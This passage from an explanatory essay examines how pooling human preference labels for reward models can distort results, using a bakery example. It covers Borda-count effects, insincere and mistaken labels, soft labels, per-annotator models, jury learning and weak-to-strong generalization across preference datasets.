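In the solution, Ask scores about 0.3 higher than Fine and about 1.5 higher than Leave. With these scores, the model's predictions differ from what people chose.

| Comparison | Labelers who choose the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine against Ask | 60% | 42% |
| Fine against Leave | 60% | 78% |
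| Ask against Leave | 100% | 82% |

Ask beats Leave every time and Fine beats Leave only 60% of the time, so on a single scale Ask looks better than Fine. More data would not correct this, because giving each option a single score cannot reproduce all three percentages.

The winner also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the developer compared Fine with Ask more than twice as often as it compared either one with Leave, Fine would win. In practice, a language model writes the answers, so a verdict on Priya could depend on how often that model produces an answer that nobody ranks first.

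Some people may think Ask is the better result because every labeler ranks it first or second. It might also be better if the 40% cared much more about the question than the 60%. Pairwise choices do not record how much people care, so the data would be the same either way. The Borda count is a defensible way to combine opinions, but developers who train on pooled choices adopt it without deciding to.

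One of the paper's authors points out in a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, that the rule also rewards insincere labels. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer Leave to Ask, Fine would have 120 points, Leave 100 and Ask 80. Their labels would be neither mistakes nor honest statements of their values.

Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, do not change the ranking in this example if everyone makes them equally often. They only move each answer's share of wins toward 50%. A shared false belief can change the ranking. Suppose some of the 40% rank Fine last only because they think, like Ben, that the bread is unsafe, and would otherwise put it above Leave. If more than half of them learned that the bread was safe, Fine would overtake Ask, even though nobody had changed their mind about which of those two was better.

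### Training on the whole distribution of labels

A model can be trained on soft labels instead of a single score, so that it learns how people split. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer an average score and a spread, and trained it to predict what share of labelers would call one answer significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other. It chose the preferred answer as often as a standard model did (66% of the time on MultiPref) and was better at detecting comparisons on which labelers strongly disagreed, with an AUC of .62 against .46. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed estimating a distribution of scores for each answer. In their experiments, this revealed hidden context in the training data and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules.

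Soft labels preserve mistakes as well as genuine disagreement. The mistakes include both the slips in a 58% split and false beliefs like Ben's. Disagreement deconvolution can remove some of the slips but not the false beliefs.

Pairwise choices can hide the reason for a split. Suppose each labeler anonymously compares one pair from a set of three answers, and each of the three possible pairs splits 50/50. Half of the labelers might have one ranking and half the exact reverse, all six possible rankings might be equally common, or everyone might be choosing at random. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when people differ in unobserved ways, developers need preferences among three answers rather than two. In this example, asking for a full ranking would reveal the two opposed groups, because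 nobody in them would put the middle answer first. It could not distinguish six equally common rankings from random choices. To tell those apart, the developer would have to ask the same people again and see whether they gave the same ranking.

### A model of each labeler

A developer who knows who gave each label can also model people separately. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity*, using 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled for the moral values expressed, such as fairness or loyalty. The annotators judged what each tweet expressed, not whether they agreed with it.

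Ren and colleagues added a layer to BERT, a small language model, to adjust its predictions to each annotator. They compared two versions of the modified model against ordinary BERT, using F1 scores out of 100 to measure how well each predicted individual annotators' labels.

| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| BERT, one prediction for everyone | 62.6 |
| With three numbers per annotator, one for each possible label | 66.8 |
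| With a larger set of weights per annotator | 72.8 |

The gains show that much of the disagreement follows patterns, but they don't show that the patterns are moral perspectives. In the smaller version, simple statistics on how often each annotator used each label worked about as well as the learned numbers. An annotator who often answered that a tweet expressed no moral value might have had a strict standard or been rushing, and the model would learn the habit either way.

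A model of each labeler filters out one-off slips, since it can't predict them, but it reproduces mistakes the person makes regularly. A model of Ben would keep condemning gifts of old bread. Because each labeler has a separate model, the developer can correct its predictions of Ben's judgments without changing those for Elif, provided that someone has asked Ben what he would say once he knows what a best-before date means.

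*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* applies a similar idea to reward models. Its method infers a hidden variable for each user and uses it to adjust the reward, instead of averaging over people. This suits questions such as how long an answer should be, where each user can get what they prefer. It is less helpful when one verdict has to apply to everyone, as in Priya's bakery.

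### Choosing a jury

When a system must give a single verdict, its developer has to decide whose opinions count. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which makes this decision explicit. The developer specifies who should sit on a jury, for example by requiring that half the jurors judging online abuse belong to the groups it targets. The system models individual labelers to predict how each juror would vote, then combines the votes into a verdict.

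The method depends on predicting how people would label items they never labeled, which can be difficult. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the version with the larger set of weights matched the pooled labels substantially worse than ordinary BERT did. They attribute this to having the model predict how annotators would label tweets very different from those they had seen.

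A jury's verdict can reflect its members' factual mistakes. If seven of twelve jurors share Ben's belief, the verdict may be "unacceptable" for a reason that all seven would withdraw if they learned the facts. The developer could fill the seats with people who know the food safety rules, or ask candidates about the facts first. But choosing jurors for their knowledge may also change the values represented on the jury. People who work in food safety, for example, might care more than others about following an employer's rules.

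### Training on one group's preferences and testing on another's

Choosing labelers for one dataset also affects how a model performs on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained weak supervisors and strong students on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B.

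With ordinary training within a single dataset, the Llama student recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling model, far more than the 10% in Burns and colleagues' experiment. The results are hard to compare because the newer supervisors were already close to the ceiling. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 88.79% and the ceiling model 88.05%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 1,000% even though the student beat its supervisor by less than one percentage point. Le and colleagues therefore also report the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points.

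Scores fell sharply on other datasets. After training on correct labels from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, the strong Llama model matched 79.3% of that dataset's test labels but only 61.0% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data. When trained on Anthropic's labels instead, it matched 72.6% of them.

Across all the transfers, students with ordinary weak-to-strong training scored 6.37 points lower on average than a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Of this gap, 5.22 points would have remained if the students had learned from correct labels in the dataset they were trained on, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points. Improving the supervisor would therefore do little for a developer whose labelers choose differently from the people who will use the model.

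Le and colleagues also tried penalizing the student when its internal representations moved away from those it had before training. This cut the loss from weak labels to 0.23 points but left the other 5.22 points of loss. Because the penalty does not identify mistakes, it might stop a student from learning an error peculiar to one group of labelers, but it could equally stop it from learning that group's distinctive values. The tests can't distinguish these effects because they count every recorded choice as correct.

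The drop between datasets doesn't measure value disagreement either, because the datasets differ in more than who labeled them. HelpSteer3's prompts are on average more than three times as long as Anthropic's, and the ratings in another helpfulness dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate these influences. They also removed tied comparisons, which may include some of the closest calls. A researcher could isolate the labelers' effect by having both groups label the same comparisons under the same instructions, then applying the own-standards test wherever the groups differed.
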